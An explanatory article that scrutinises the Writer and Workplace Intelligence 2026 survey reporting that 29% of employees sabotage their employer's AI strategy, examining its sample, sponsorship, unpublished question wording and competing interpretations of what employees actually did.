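# The 2026 Writer survey on employees who say they sabotage their company's AI plans

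## Whom the survey asked and what it reported

According to a survey by Writer (2026), which sells AI software to large businesses, 29% of employees admit to sabotaging their employer's AI strategy, as do 44% of Gen Z employees (those born from about 1997 to 2012). An AI strategy is a company's plan for which AI tools to use, for what work and under what rules.

"Sabotage" is Writer's word, and Writer uses it broadly. Its examples are entering company information into public AI tools, using tools the employer has not approved (often called shadow AI) and refusing to use AI. Angelo (2026), in *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job*, a news story for *Fortune*, added more hostile acts, such as deliberately turning in poor work to make AI look ineffective. Most people will think of hostile acts like these when they hear "sabotage", so it matters how many of the 29% reported them.

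Writer's press release of 7 April 2026 had a headline about layoffs and listed sabotage fifth among six problems, most of which executives had described. Sixty percent of the executives said they plan to lay off employees who can't or won't use AI. Fifty-four percent said that adopting AI is tearing their company apart, and 48% called adoption a massive disappointment, although 97% also said that AI had been beneficial. Seventy-six percent of executives called sabotage a serious threat to their company's future. *Fortune* put the sabotage finding in a headline the day after the release, and other outlets followed.

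### The two firms behind the survey

Writer, founded in 2020 and based in San Francisco, sells a platform on which marketing, sales and other business teams build AI agents, which are AI systems that use other software to carry out tasks with several steps. A company's IT department supervises these agents centrally. Writer also trains its own language models, called Palmyra. It named Accenture, L'Oréal, Salesforce and Uber among its customers in *68% of C-suite Say AI Adoption Has Caused Division at Their Company* (2025), the press release for an earlier survey.

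Writer sells a remedy for the problems its survey describes. If employees paste company data into public chatbots and executives cannot control which tools people use, an approved platform under IT supervision looks like a sensible purchase. Writer makes this connection itself in *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026), an article that summarises the results. The article describes the failures of other companies, then states that Writer built its product around the missing requirement, and finally gives 333% as the average return on investment for Writer's customers.

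Workplace Intelligence, the research agency that carried out the survey with Writer, is part of the same commercial arrangement. Writer calls it an "independent research firm", but in its *About Us*, the agency offers to produce and promote content that "generates publicity and marketing leads" for its clients. According to its *Research Campaigns*, it also markets the findings of its studies to build the client's brand and increase its market share.

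Workplace Intelligence's *Case Study* presents the 2026 survey as work for a client, Writer. It includes a testimonial from Writer's vice president of communications, who praises the agency for "driving lead velocity" (in marketing, a lead is a possible customer who has left contact details). The vice president reports over 100 media hits and 1.2 billion impressions in the first four weeks after the firms' last joint survey.

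Both firms stood to gain from a widely reported result, and "sabotage" attracts more attention than "unapproved software use". This doesn't make the numbers false. Companies often commission good surveys, and an agency that invented its data would not stay in business long. But the firms' interest in the result is a reason to look closely at who answered and what they were asked.

### Who could be in the sample

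Workplace Intelligence surveyed 1,200 employees and 1,200 C-suite executives (chief executives, chief financial officers and other top managers) between 17 December 2025 and 25 January 2026. Writer describes all 2,400 as knowledge workers, meaning people whose job is mainly handling information, usually in an office. They worked in nearly 30 industries, at organisations with from 100 to more than 10,000 employees.

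The press release lists the countries as the US, the UK, Ireland, Benelux, France and Germany. Counting Benelux as Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg makes eight countries, which matches the number in EMARKETER's *Gen Z workers undermine, sabotage company AI plans*. The download page for the full report, Writer's *AI adoption in the enterprise* (2026), instead lists the US, UK, France, Germany and Australia. The press release is probably right, since the news coverage refers to the US, the UK and Europe, and no other source mentions Australians. Writer does not state in either place how many people came from each country.

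The download page has other discrepancies with accounts of the survey, though the 29% figure is the same everywhere. The page gives 97% as the share of employees who benefit personally from AI, while EMARKETER, using the same survey, gives 86% for AI in general and 97% for AI agents. The page also gives 61% as the share of chief executives who fear for their jobs over AI, while the press release gives 64%.

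Two rules decided who could take part, and both affect the result. Under the first, employees qualified only if they already used generative AI at work, meaning software, such as a chatbot, that produces text, images or code on request. Executives qualified only if their company permitted such tools. An employee who had never used these tools, or had tried one and given it up, could not be among the 1,200.

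Respondents had to use AI to qualify, which is an odd requirement for a finding about resistance. Refusing to use AI is one of Writer's three examples of sabotage, yet anyone who refused completely would have been excluded. The refusers in the sample must therefore use AI for some tasks and decline it for others, or use a chatbot they like and ignore the one their employer bought. Excluding complete refusers should make the survey understate resistance in the workforce as a whole. But surveying only AI users should also inflate the result, because only they can use AI in ways their employer has forbidden. Without figures for non-users, it is hard to say which effect is larger.

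Unlike the published eligibility rule for executives, the one for employees does not mention a company's permission. As worded, it would have admitted someone who quietly used a chatbot at a firm that bans them, and that person's everyday chatbot use would have counted as sabotage under Writer's definition.

The people who qualified were fairly heavy users of AI. In its summary article, Writer reports that 70% of the employees used AI tools for at least 30 minutes a day and that 52% used AI agents. Three quarters of the sample worked at companies with three or more AI vendors.

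The second rule concerned departments. Human resources, finance, customer support, legal, marketing and sales each supplied 17% of respondents after rounding, or about 200 of the 1,200 employees. Companies do not have as many lawyers as salespeople, so the even split must reflect quotas, and the 29% figure gives legal the same weight as sales. Writer calls the group "non-technical employees". It excludes software engineers, data scientists and IT staff, as well as people in research, operations and production. Some of those groups have used AI tools the longest, but we cannot tell from the survey whether they sabotage more or less than the marketing department.

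Half of the respondents the survey calls employees are managers. The seniority chart on the download page divides all respondents into 50% C-suite, 25% managers and 25% individual contributors, who supervise nobody. About 600 of the 1,200 employees therefore had people reporting to them. The familiar picture of junior staff quietly undermining their bosses' plans can describe at most part of the group, and Writer's press release does not separate managers' answers from those of the people they manage.

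The size of the Gen Z group is less clear. According to the same page, Gen Z made up 20% of the sample, millennials 34%, Gen X 31% and baby boomers 15%. If these percentages cover only employees, the 44% figure is based on 240 people. If they cover all 2,400 respondents, the number of Gen Z employees is 480 minus any Gen Z executives who took part. Writer also doesn't give the birth years it used to define each generation.

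Comparisons between the survey's executives and employees are also limited because nothing in the published method indicates that the two groups worked at the same companies. The 76% of executives who call sabotage a serious threat are giving an opinion about their own staff, whom the survey may never have reached, rather than about the 1,200 employees who answered the other questionnaire.

### Twenty-nine percent of whom?

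The 29% is a share of the 1,200 employees, or about 348 people, not of all 2,400 respondents. The press release gives no matching figure for executives, so readers can't calculate a rate of sabotage for everyone who took part.

The 29% refers to the 1,200 employees surveyed, but some coverage makes it easy to mistake for a share of all 2,400 respondents. Angelo correctly writes "employees" but gives the 29% in the same sentence that introduces the study as a survey of 2,400 knowledge workers, so a hurried reader will connect the two numbers. Fast Company's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company’s AI strategy* (2026) is more misleading, because it applies the 29% to "workers surveyed" and in the next sentence counts the executives among 2,400 "workers". ITPro's *How to prevent employees from sabotaging AI rollouts* correctly reports the figure as 29% of 1,200 employees.

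Others have applied the figure to people outside the sample. Wilkins, in *Gen Z Sabotaging AI at Work So It Won’t Take Their Job*, correctly separates the 1,200 workers from the 1,200 executives, but then writes of "nearly a third of all workers" trying to wreck their company's AI systems. The survey covered only AI users in six office departments of companies with at least 100 people. It doesn't support claims about nurses, drivers or shop assistants, employees of smaller firms, or people who don't use AI.

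Writer makes a similar mistake in its own headline. It claims that "60% of companies" plan to lay off employees who won't adopt AI, but the 60% is a share of executives. Several of them might work for the same company, and a chief marketing officer who expects layoffs does not necessarily speak for the firm.

### The survey of the year before

The 2026 survey was Writer's second with Workplace Intelligence on the subject. For the first, the agency questioned 800 employees and 800 C-suite executives in the US between 29 November and 24 December 2024. Writer published the results on 18 March 2025. The headline finding was that 31% of employees, or about 248 people, said they were sabotaging their company's generative AI strategy.

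The entry rules were the same. Employees had to use generative AI at work, and executives had to work at companies that allowed it. Writer's *Generative AI adoption in the enterprise* (2025), the full report on that survey, explains that most research had taken a broad view of AI at work, and the firms wanted the attitudes of people with first-hand experience. But 81% of the employees had used generative AI at work for a year or less, and 41% for six months or less.

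The employees came from the same six departments as in 2026, though in unequal shares. They came from a narrower range of industries, with 32% in financial services, 27% in technology, 23% in healthcare and life sciences, and 18% in retail and consumer goods. The two samples look similar in company size and seniority in the charts on Writer's download pages.

| Share of sample | 2025 survey | 2026 survey |
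|---|---|---|
| Companies with 100–999 employees | 38% | 42% |
| Companies with 1,000–4,999 | 38% | 33% |
| Companies with 5,000–9,999 | 13% | 12% |
| Companies with 10,000 or more | 11% | 13% |
| C-suite executives | 50% | 50% |
| Managers | 21% | 25% |
| Individual contributors | 29% | 25% |

The first survey also produced a figure of 41% for younger workers, but Writer's documents are inconsistent about whom it describes. The running text of the full report twice gives it for "Millennial and Gen Z employees" together. A call-out on the same page as one of those passages gives it for Gen Z alone, as do the 2025 press release and the download page, where Writer (2025) describes 41% of Gen Z employees as "actively sabotaging" their company's strategy. The trade press repeated the Gen Z version, for instance in Virtualization Review's *Enterprise AI Survey Shows Divisions Tension and Sabotage*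 (2025).

Both versions could be true if millennials and Gen Z answered alike, but it is more likely that somebody shortened the label. EMARKETER sets the 41% beside the 44% from 2026 as if Gen Z's share had risen three points. If the 41% includes millennials, EMARKETER is comparing two different groups.

### The missing question

Writer gives the 29% figure in its press release, on its download page and in its summary article, but none of them includes the question Workplace Intelligence asked about sabotage in the 2026 survey. The press coverage found for this report doesn't include the wording either.

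The 2025 report is only a little more helpful. In it, Writer prints many of its questions above the charts, but not the one behind the 31%. It does print the follow-up question for employees counted as saboteurs: "What are the main reasons you're working against your company's generative AI strategy?" "Working against" is milder than "sabotaging", but it still presumes that the respondent opposes the strategy.

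A figure like 29% could come from asking people outright whether they are sabotaging, or working against, their company's AI strategy. It could also come from giving them a list of acts and counting everyone who ticked at least one. These methods would pick out quite different people. An accountant who uses a personal chatbot account to finish a report faster would almost certainly answer no to the direct question, but would count as a saboteur under the second method.

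Writer reports that 29% of employees say they sabotage their company's AI plans, for example by entering company information into public tools. Its summary article also reports that 35% of employees have entered proprietary information into public AI tools. Writer's use of examples suggests that the survey counted anyone who chose an action from a list, but if entering such information were enough to count, the total would be at least 35%. Unless the 35% comes from a differently worded question, some employees who did this were not counted as saboteurs.

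## Four ways of reading the result

Commentators don't have the wording of the question Workplace Intelligence asked, so they have to guess what the 29% were doing and why. Writer and Workplace Intelligence say the resistance is real and dangerous, and they blame poor management for it. Wilkins and several others think employees are sensibly protecting their livelihoods. Some security specialists suspect that much of the "sabotage" is ordinary work done with better tools than the company offers. TechCentral, a South African technology news site, shares that suspicion and also warns readers to keep the survey's sponsor in mind. Some people hold two of these positions at once.

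### Poor management breeds sabotage

Writer's argument starts with executives. According to its summary article, 73% of chief executives feel stress or anxiety about their company's AI strategy, and 38% describe the stress as high or crippling. Writer argues that executives under this pressure produce strategies meant mostly for appearances. Seventy-five percent of them say their AI strategy is more for show than for guidance, and 39% have no formal plan for earning revenue from AI tools.

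The results then disappoint. Only 29% of executives report a significant return on investment from generative AI (coincidentally the same as the share of admitted saboteurs), and 23% report one from AI agents. The share who call adoption a massive disappointment rose from 34% in the first survey to 48% in the second. Companies turn to layoffs, which Writer regards as a symptom of the failed strategy. Employees lose trust in their leaders, and some start working against the plan. Only 35% of employees say their manager is an AI champion, Writer's term for someone who has embraced the technology and promotes it at work. Writer concludes that resistance "becomes the rational response" where managers can't guide their staff and executives resort to threats.

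Writer still considers the resistance dangerous. 76% of executives call sabotage a serious threat, and 67% believe an employee's use of an unapproved AI tool has already caused a leak or security breach at their company.

In a passage that Wilkins quotes, the 2026 report recommends "investing in higher-quality AI platforms and partners", advice that also promotes Writer's own platform. The report also advises companies to involve employees in adopting AI and to be open about what they intend to use it for. The press release adds documented plans, measurable business goals and rules for supervising AI agents.

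People with no stake in Writer's product have also blamed management. Law (2026) writes in *Why Enterprise AI Rollouts Are Failing* that the attention to Gen Z is misplaced and that 75% calling their strategy a show "reframes the whole picture". For *Are your workers actively sabotaging your AI rollout?*, Smith (2026) interviewed two Canadian executives about the survey. One of them, Brent Dul of the recruitment company Randstad Canada, said employees can't buy into AI because they feel it is "designed to replace them", and that employers earn trust by training people openly.

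Aram Arslanian, who runs a leadership firm in Vancouver, told Smith that companies introduce AI in the wrong order. In the model he uses, people start out not considering a change, then weigh it up, prepare for it, act on it and keep it up. Most companies skip the first two stages and begin with training, before their staff have accepted that anything needs to change. Arslanian estimates that about 60% of any workforce is neutral and follows its colleagues. If many employees are doing things they know they shouldn't, nobody has had the right conversations with that 60%.

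The consulting and research firm Gartner has since adopted the word "sabotage" too. *일부러 AI 못 쓰는 척해요”... 전세계 직장인들 사이서 확산 중인 ‘AI 사보타주’* (Lee, 2026), a Korean news story of 1 December, reports that Gartner calls AI sabotage an emerging business risk and expects it to keep companies from recovering about half of their AI spending by 2028. Gartner describes employees who pretend to be bad at using AI and keep working as before, who secretly use their own tools, and who distort prompts or leave out data so that the output is poor. It attributes this to job insecurity, threatened professional identity and distrust of the company's strategy. It advises companies to explain how each employee's role will change. Gartner found that AI use rises by up to 24% when employees understand their future role and are confident their work has value.

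Much of Writer's account is plausible, and its first survey offers some support. In it, 89% of executives but only 57% of employees said their company had a generative AI strategy, which suggests that leaders had explained it badly. But the gap also makes the sabotage figure look odd, because unless all of the 31% who admitted to sabotage that year were among the 57%, some of them were working against a plan they didn't know existed.

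The weak point is Writer's claim that each of its separate findings causes the next. Neither the press release nor the summary article compares sabotage at companies with sham strategies to sabotage at companies with real ones. The executives and employees surveyed may not have worked at the same companies, so their answers can't be used to make that comparison.

The trend between the two surveys doesn't support Writer's explanation either. The share of executives who said AI was tearing their company apart rose from 42% to 54%, and disappointment rose by 14 points. If failed strategies breed sabotage, sabotage should have risen too, but the share of employees who admitted it fell from 31% to 29%. The first survey covered only the US, so this is weak evidence against Writer's explanation.

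Writer presents it as a sign of broken trust that 80% of Gen Z employees trust AI more than their manager for certain tasks, such as performance feedback and career advice. This reflects badly on managers, but employees who would rather take career advice from AI than from their boss seem unlikely to be hostile to AI.

### Resistance as self-defence

Wilkins accepts that employees are trying to wreck their companies' AI systems and asks why they shouldn't. Wilkins argues that losing a job to automation is a financial catastrophe that delays buying a home, lowers lifetime earnings and reduces the chances of marrying. Employees have "close to zero control" over how their firms are run, so they can't vote the plan down. Wilkins concludes that they have "very rational reasons to resist", especially if the AI revolution is as near as executives claim.

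Charles Radclyffe, founder of the software company EA Global AI, told ITPro that much of the supposed sabotage is "simply a rational human response to how AI is being introduced". Radclyffe argued that employers have spent decades asking people to behave like robots, by following processes, filling in forms and moving data between systems. Now that machines can do this work, employers are surprised when people push back.

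EMARKETER, a market research company, calls AI adoption "a labor problem, not a tech issue". It considers employees' worries legitimate because 69% of the executives in Writer's survey reported layoffs due to AI. Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company’s AI* (2026) connects the resistance with smaller paychecks.

Dean Furman, who trains South African companies to use AI, told TechCentral that managers are delighted when a task that took two days takes 20 minutes, but employees would rather hide the time saved because it makes them look less valuable. Furman sees this mostly at companies whose leaders have a reputation for ruthlessness. Among lawyers, actuaries and other senior professionals, he finds a different motive. They have trained for so long that they refuse to believe AI could match them. Furman thinks they are wrong, which makes their resistance hard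 to describe as rational self-defence.

The most common historical comparison is with the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century. The journalist Brian Merchant, who wrote a book about them called *Blood in the Machine*, has done much to revive their reputation. He writes about automation in general rather than Writer's survey, but he makes the most developed case that workers who resist a technology may understand it perfectly well.

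In *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026), Merchant rejects the idea that the Luddites feared machines they didn't understand. They were skilled workers who used machinery at home, set their own hours and often modified their own equipment. Merchant cites the wide frame as an example of what they opposed. It was a cruder version of the frame they knitted stockings on. A less skilled worker could quickly make pieces of cloth on it and stitch them together, but the seam made the product fall apart sooner.

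The law at first protected knitters and weavers by requiring anyone entering the cloth trade to serve a seven-year apprenticeship and meet standards of quality, but factory owners ignored these rules. The workers asked Parliament to enforce them, to set a minimum wage and to stop employers from paying in goods instead of money. Parliament refused and repealed the existing protections, when the law also banned collective bargaining. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* similarly describes these craftsmen as objecting to who controlled the machines and who profited from them.

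Merchant sees a similar contest over AI. Translators now correct a machine's output instead of translating, and their employers pay them less because the work supposedly takes less skill. The mere possibility of replacement gives managers leverage against anyone who asks for a raise or tries to organise a union, however good the technology is. In an interview promoted by the AI Now Institute, Merchant warned of "a wide gulf" between technology executives' forecasts and what is happening in workplaces. Wilkins's argument is weaker if those forecasts are wrong, but Merchant's would still hold.

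*Why office workers are turning against AI* (Merchant, 2026) discusses an analysis of workers' reviews of their employers on Glassdoor. Of the reviews that mentioned AI, 81% did so favourably in 2019 and 43% in 2026. People in leadership roles were the most positive, and insurance claims adjusters were 98% negative. Merchant concludes that people like AI at work when they can decide when to use it and feel safe from replacement. Accountability also matters, because nobody disciplines an executive over a faulty AI-written memo, while accountants and customer service staff have to answer for their mistakes. People who choose to post reviews aren't a fair sample of workers, but the gap between leaders and everyone else is at least consistent with Merchant's explanation.

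The sociologist Alex Hanna, who leads a project called the Luddite Lab, takes a similar view. In an interview for *AI Is Class Warfare. Workers Are Fighting Back* (Hayes, 2026), Hanna describes AI as "a cudgel against the working class". Like Merchant, Hanna is describing employers' use of AI in general.

The comparison with the Luddites fits an employee who deliberately spoils AI output to protect a job, but it fits badly for one who pastes a company document into ChatGPT, since that person is using more AI than the employer wants. The Luddites also acted together, as Hayes points out in *What Today's Workers Can Learn From Machine-Breaking Luddites*, while people mostly do the things on Writer's list alone and keep quiet about them.

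Merchant advises workers to act collectively and openly. When asked in Hayes's *The AI Boom Is a Corporate Project. It Can Be Disrupted* where people are breaking things today, Merchant named Flock cameras, which read licence plates for the police. For workplaces, Merchant recommended public shaming and, as the more durable defence, union contracts. One example from the conversation with Bateman is the PEN Guild, a journalists' union whose contract requires management to give notice before introducing AI that seriously affects members' work.

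### People getting their work done

TechCentral argues that much of what Writer calls sabotage is shadow AI, in which employees use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini because the approved tools are slower, less capable or not yet available. In many cases, it says, they are getting on with their jobs before their employer's purchasing and risk departments have caught up. TechCentral accepts that pasting customer data into a public chatbot is a real security problem, but says it is "not straightforwardly sabotage".

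The specialists whom ITPro interviewed mostly agree. Radclyffe, who defends resistance as rational, also thinks that shadow AI often occurs "because the approved tools aren't very good", and that a company whose staff use something else should conclude that either the technology is unfit for its purpose or the incentives are wrong. Adam Gaca of the technology consultancy Future Processing says employers encourage people to use AI without making clear where it improves results or how they will judge the work. He calls switching tools or working around the official system "a fairly natural response" to this. Oliver Simonnet, a researcher at the security company CultureAI, blames rules that have become "a blocker rather than an enabler".

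This interpretation explains why people who use AI every day would be counted as resisting it. It also fits other studies' findings that companies lag behind their staff. Fortune (2025) reported on an MIT study in which 40% of companies had bought official chatbot subscriptions, while employees at more than 90% used personal ones. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) found that employees are often moving faster than their organisations. In Writer's first survey, too, 35% of employees were paying for AI tools themselves because their employer didn't provide the ones they wanted.

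This explanation doesn't fit some of the reported acts, however. Tampering with performance figures doesn't get more work done, and refusing to use AI isn't a shortcut. The Star's *Survey* (2025), a news story about Writer's first survey, noted that "sabotage" in that survey covered acts of varying seriousness, and an explanation that fits the mildest may not fit the rest. The explanation is also most plausible if Workplace Intelligence counted acts from a list, because people who were just trying to do their jobs probably wouldn't have called what they did sabotage.

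Writer's remedy combines better tools with reassurance about jobs. If people go around the official tools because those tools are bad, buying better ones would solve much of the problem, and Writer's sales pitch would be reasonable advice. Reassurance would do little for someone who only wanted a faster chatbot.

### A vendor's number

TechCentral urges caution about a vendor's research that tells executives to move faster on AI. It adds that what managers call sabotage may be employees' wariness of tools that invent facts, misrepresent sources or expose sensitive data. It also notes that the findings are self-reported, and that Writer asserts a link between AI use and promotion without establishing it. Writer reports that heavy users of AI were about three times as likely as slow adopters to have received both a raise and a promotion in the past year. AI may have helped them, but ambitious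 employees might also be quicker to adopt whatever their bosses favor.

At its strongest, the suspicion is that Writer chose the topic, the label and which findings to promote, and that the result describes Writer's market better than it describes the workforce. Parts of the published material support this. The full report on the first survey includes boxes headed "The Writer advantage" among its findings. According to one, 77% of employees who use Writer feel their company is ahead of its competitors in generative AI, compared with 56% of those who don't.

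Writer is also careless with its own numbers, in ways that make the crisis look worse. In its summary article, it says that 79% of organisations face challenges in adopting AI, "a double-digit increase from 2025", but the figure in its 2025 report was 72%, only seven points lower. It also says in the article that 69% of companies are "planning layoffs due to AI", while in a press release from the same day it reports that 69% of executives say their company is already making such layoffs. Near the top of its download page, Writer states that only 23% of companies see a significant return on investment, but further down it specifies that this figure is for AI agents. Its figure for generative AI is 29%.

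None of these slips directly affects the sabotage figure, but they show that readers can't rely on Writer's summaries for exact meanings. This is a problem because the disagreement is about what "sabotage" means.

The criticism has so far come from journalists. Angelo, Wilkins, ITPro and TechCentral quote no survey methodologist or labour scholar on the quality of the numbers. Suspicion of the sponsor is also no basis for estimating the true percentage, or even for concluding that Writer's figure is too high. A reader who discounted everyone with something to sell would have few commentators left, because CultureAI sells software for controlling how employees use AI, Radclyffe sells software to large companies, Furman sells training and Gartner sells advice.

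### The facts in dispute

Most of this disagreement is about facts, above all what the employees did. If most of them were pasting text into chatbots or using their own accounts, TechCentral is right that the word "sabotage" misleads. If a large share were spoiling work on purpose, Writer has found something serious, and the rebellion Wilkins defends is real. Whether the percentages are sound matters to everyone except those who already dismiss them, because if the sample was poor, the true share of office workers could be much smaller or larger than 29%.

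It also matters whether Gen Z really differs. Young people with entry-level jobs might have more to fear from automation, which would support Wilkins, or they might just use more chatbots, which would support TechCentral. The motive is also unclear, because only 30% of the admitted saboteurs gave fear of losing their job as a reason, and the rest may not have acted in self-defence in Wilkins's sense. The harm depends on what employees did, since losing customer data is a different problem from staff ignoring a chatbot they never wanted.

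## Which acts were counted as sabotage

The best-known definition of sabotage comes from the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical American union, whose members called it the "conscientious withdrawal of efficiency". They meant deliberately working slowly, bungling the job or getting in the way, none of which requires smashing anything. The economist Thorstein Veblen discussed this definition in a 1919 essay, *On the Nature and Uses of Sabotage*. He complained that newspapers hostile to organised labour had dwelt on the violent cases, which made the word more useful for denouncing people than for understanding them.

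Researchers who study misconduct at work put more weight on intent to harm. They group theft, abuse of colleagues, deliberate poor work and damage to property under the name "counterproductive work behaviour", and they leave out accidents and honest incompetence, however expensive. Michael Crino's 1994 definition of employee sabotage requires an intent to damage, disrupt or subvert the organisation's operations. A warehouse worker who skips a safety check to get home early has broken a rule and may cause an accident, but this isn't sabotage unless the worker meant to cause the accident.

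Both definitions depend on purpose. An act is clearly sabotage if a person can't do it without intending to hold back or harm the employer's work. Many other acts could be sabotage or could result from haste or ignorance, and if a survey asks only whether people did them, the answers don't show which.

### The acts in the 2026 survey

Writer's press release gives three examples of sabotage: entering data into public tools, using unapproved tools and refusing to use AI. Journalists who covered the survey add others, though their lists differ slightly. ITPro adds opting out of AI training and ignoring the company's AI guidelines. Angelo reports tampering with performance reviews and deliberately doing poor work. Wilkins adds knowingly using low-quality AI output without fixing it.

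A fourth account, Workplace Insight's *Workers sabotage AI rollout as mistrust in the tech grows, survey finds*, reports that employees ignored new processes and pretended to use AI systems. The other three mention neither act, so this version is best treated with caution.

Some of these are probably the same survey item in different words. Angelo refers to performance "reviews", while ITPro refers to performance "metrics". "Metrics" is more likely to be right, because Writer used that word in its 2025 report and altering someone's annual review would be an indirect way to make software look bad.

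The two descriptions of poor work are harder to reconcile. Producing bad work to discredit AI is clearly sabotage, but leaving a chatbot's mistakes uncorrected often results from laziness or a tight deadline, and it seems to be very common. Fortune (2025) reported that 40% of workers surveyed by the Stanford Social Media Lab and the coaching company BetterUp had come across "workslop", low-quality AI-generated work passed on by colleagues, in the previous month. If the item was worded as Wilkins describes it, some of the employees Writer counted as saboteurs may simply have been producing workslop.

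Writer doesn't give a percentage for each act in its 2026 press release, summary article or download page, and neither do the journalists. ITPro describes uploading sensitive data to unapproved tools and tampering with metrics as "extreme cases". That description is probably wrong for uploading, because it was the most common act in the first survey.

### The breakdown from 2025

Writer did publish figures for separate acts in its 2025 report, under the heading "The top ways workers are retaliating". Twenty-seven percent of employees had entered company information into an unapproved generative AI tool, 20% used tools their employer didn't allow, and 16% knew of an AI security leak and didn't report it. Writer also reported that "1 out of 10 workers" were tampering with performance metrics to make AI seem to underperform, deliberately producing low-quality output, refusing to use AI tools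 or their output, or refusing AI training.

That last sentence could mean either that about 10% of employees did each of the four things or that about 10% did at least one of them. Workplace Insight's *A third of employees are quietly sabotaging workplace AI* uses the second reading.

The table combines the two years. Its last column shows whether a person must intend harm for the act to be what it is.

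| Act | Share of employees, 2025 | In accounts of the 2026 survey | Uses or avoids AI | Requires intent to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering company information into an unapproved or public tool | 27% | Yes | Uses | No |
| Using tools the employer doesn't permit | 20% | Yes | Uses | No |
| Not reporting a known AI security leak | 16% | No | Neither | No |
| Tampering with metrics so that AI seems to underperform | About 1 in 10, alone or combined with the next three | Yes | Neither | Yes |
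| Producing poor output on purpose | As above | Yes | Usually uses | Yes |
| Refusing AI tools or their output | As above | Yes | Avoids | No |
| Refusing AI training | As above | Yes | Avoids | No |
| Leaving poor AI output uncorrected | Not given | Yes | Uses | No |
| Ignoring the company's AI guidelines | Not given | Yes | Could be either | No |
| Pretending to use AI | Not given | In one account | Avoids | No |

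Only two of the ten acts clearly meet the standard. Refusing to use AI is the hardest to classify because it depends on the employee's motive. Someone who avoids a tool to keep the work slow, knowing it would halve the time a task takes, is withdrawing efficiency in the sense the union meant. But an employee who refuses because the tool makes mistakes is trying to do the job properly, even if they are wrong about the tool. Failing to report a leak is a serious lapse, but people keep quiet about leaks for many reasons, including fear of being blamed for causing them.

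Many employees may still have committed the two clearly hostile acts. If about 10% of the 800 employees did each, then 80 to 160 people did at least one, depending on how far the groups overlap. That is about a third to nearly two thirds of the 248 employees whom Writer counted as saboteurs. If the 10% figure covers all four acts together, at most 80 people committed the two hostile ones, and the number could be much smaller. Even 40 people deliberately spoiling work would matter to an employer, but they would make up 5% of the employees rather than 31%.

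The more common acts account for most of the headline figure. The percentages appear to be shares of all employees, because Writer refers to "workers" here and uses "employees who are sabotaging" only when it discusses their reasons. If entering company information into an unapproved tool was enough to count as sabotage, that act alone would account for 27 of the 31 percentage points. The other four points, about 32 people, would include everyone who tampered, refused or kept quiet about a leak but hadn't also entered company information into an unapproved tool.

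The breakdown suggests that the wording affected people's answers. Anyone who enters company information into an unapproved tool has used an unapproved tool, but the share who admitted to using one was seven points smaller than the share who admitted to entering company information into one. At least 7% of employees therefore admitted to entering the information but not to using the tool. Perhaps some had done it once and since stopped. Others may have taken "not approved" to mean that nobody had checked the tool yet, and "not permitted" to mean that it was banned.

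Writer also encouraged a misreading in 2025, when its list of key findings explained sabotage as "refusing to use AI tools or outputs", one of the rarer acts. TechRepublic then reported that 31% of employees admitted to refusing, about three times the share Writer had found who did so.

### More leakers than saboteurs

Writer counted 29% of employees in the 2026 survey as saboteurs, but its summary article reports that 35% had entered proprietary information into public AI tools, which Writer calls sabotage. If both figures are shares of the 1,200 employees, Writer left out at least 72 people who had done this.

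One possible explanation is that the 35% is a share of a smaller group than the 29%. Workplace Intelligence might have put the question only to some of the employees, such as those who use unapproved tools. If that group was no more than about 83% of the sample, everyone who entered information would fit within the 29%. This is possible because Writer is imprecise elsewhere about which group a percentage refers to. But here it writes "employees" without qualification, so its text doesn't support this explanation.

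The figures more likely come from separate questions. Writer reports the 35% in a section on security, well away from the sabotage figure, and follows it with a chart titled "Why are you using unapproved generative AI tools at work?" So the questionnaire had at least one question about unapproved tools that didn't mention sabotage.

A separate question could easily have used different words. Suppose a company approves ChatGPT, a public tool, and a sales manager pastes in a confidential forecast. That manager belongs in the 35%, but wouldn't have ticked an item about "non-approved" tools, Writer's wording in 2025. This explanation works only if "public tools" in the 2026 press release is a loose paraphrase of the questionnaire.

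Workplace Intelligence may instead have asked employees outright whether they sabotage their company's AI plans, in which case 29% said yes and others who had pasted in company data said no. Writer's wording fits this possibility. In its press release, Writer says employees "admit to sabotaging", and on its download page it says they are "actively sabotaging".

The 2025 results make it hard to believe that so many people accepted such a label. In that survey, 90% of employees said they were optimistic about their company's approach to generative AI, so only about 80 of the 800 were not. Even if all 80 were saboteurs, the other 168 saboteurs, about two thirds of the total, were optimistic about the approach they were supposedly sabotaging. Seventy-seven percent of employees also said the term "AI champion" described them completely or somewhat, so at least 8% were both champions and saboteurs.

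These overlaps are much easier to understand if employees ticked acts on a list and Writer supplied the word "sabotage" afterwards, although someone can be optimistic about a plan and still ignore parts of it. Workplace Insight described the 2025 group as staff who admitted to behaviour that "could be classed as sabotage", which also fits a list but is only a journalist's paraphrase.

The documents therefore best fit a survey that used separate questions, with the sabotage figure probably coming from a list of acts. If the list had a loaded introduction, such as a question about how people had worked against their company's strategy, that would explain why some respondents who had pasted in data didn't tick that box. This is a guess that only the questionnaire could confirm.

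### Unapproved use is ordinary

Staff at companies other than the survey company's clients also use AI without permission. WalkMe, an SAP-owned company whose product guides employees through their other software, commissioned a larger survey for *The State of Digital Adoption 2026* (2026). An outside agency questioned 2,050 office and hybrid workers and 1,700 senior leaders, all at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Forty-five percent of the workers had used unapproved AI tools in the past 30 days.

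WalkMe also reports that 36% used unapproved tools with confidential company, customer or employee data. The English wording could mean 36% of all workers, but WalkMe's Japanese press release, *記録的なAI投資にもかかわらず、企業は従業員1人あたり年間51営業日をテクノロジーフリクションで損失* (2026), gives the figure as 36% of those who used unapproved tools, or 16% of all workers. The release is an abridged translation and the English original takes precedence, so the correct base remains uncertain.

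In an earlier WalkMe survey, the figure for unapproved use was much higher, at nearly 80% of employees (SAP, 2025). The polling firm Propeller Insights conducted that survey in July 2025 with 1,000 working adults in the US. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because everyone in the 2025 survey used AI at work, while a third of the workers in the 2026 survey hadn't used AI at all. Among AI users alone, the 2026 figure rises from 45% to about 67%, and differences in country and wording could account for much of the remaining gap.

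These figures make Writer's 29% look surprisingly low. All the employees Writer surveyed used AI at work, and Writer lists unapproved use as sabotage. If unapproved use alone were enough to count, and Writer's sample resembled WalkMe's, about two thirds of them should have qualified. WalkMe surveyed only large organisations, so the samples differ, but this is another hint that many rule-breakers weren't counted as saboteurs in Writer's survey.

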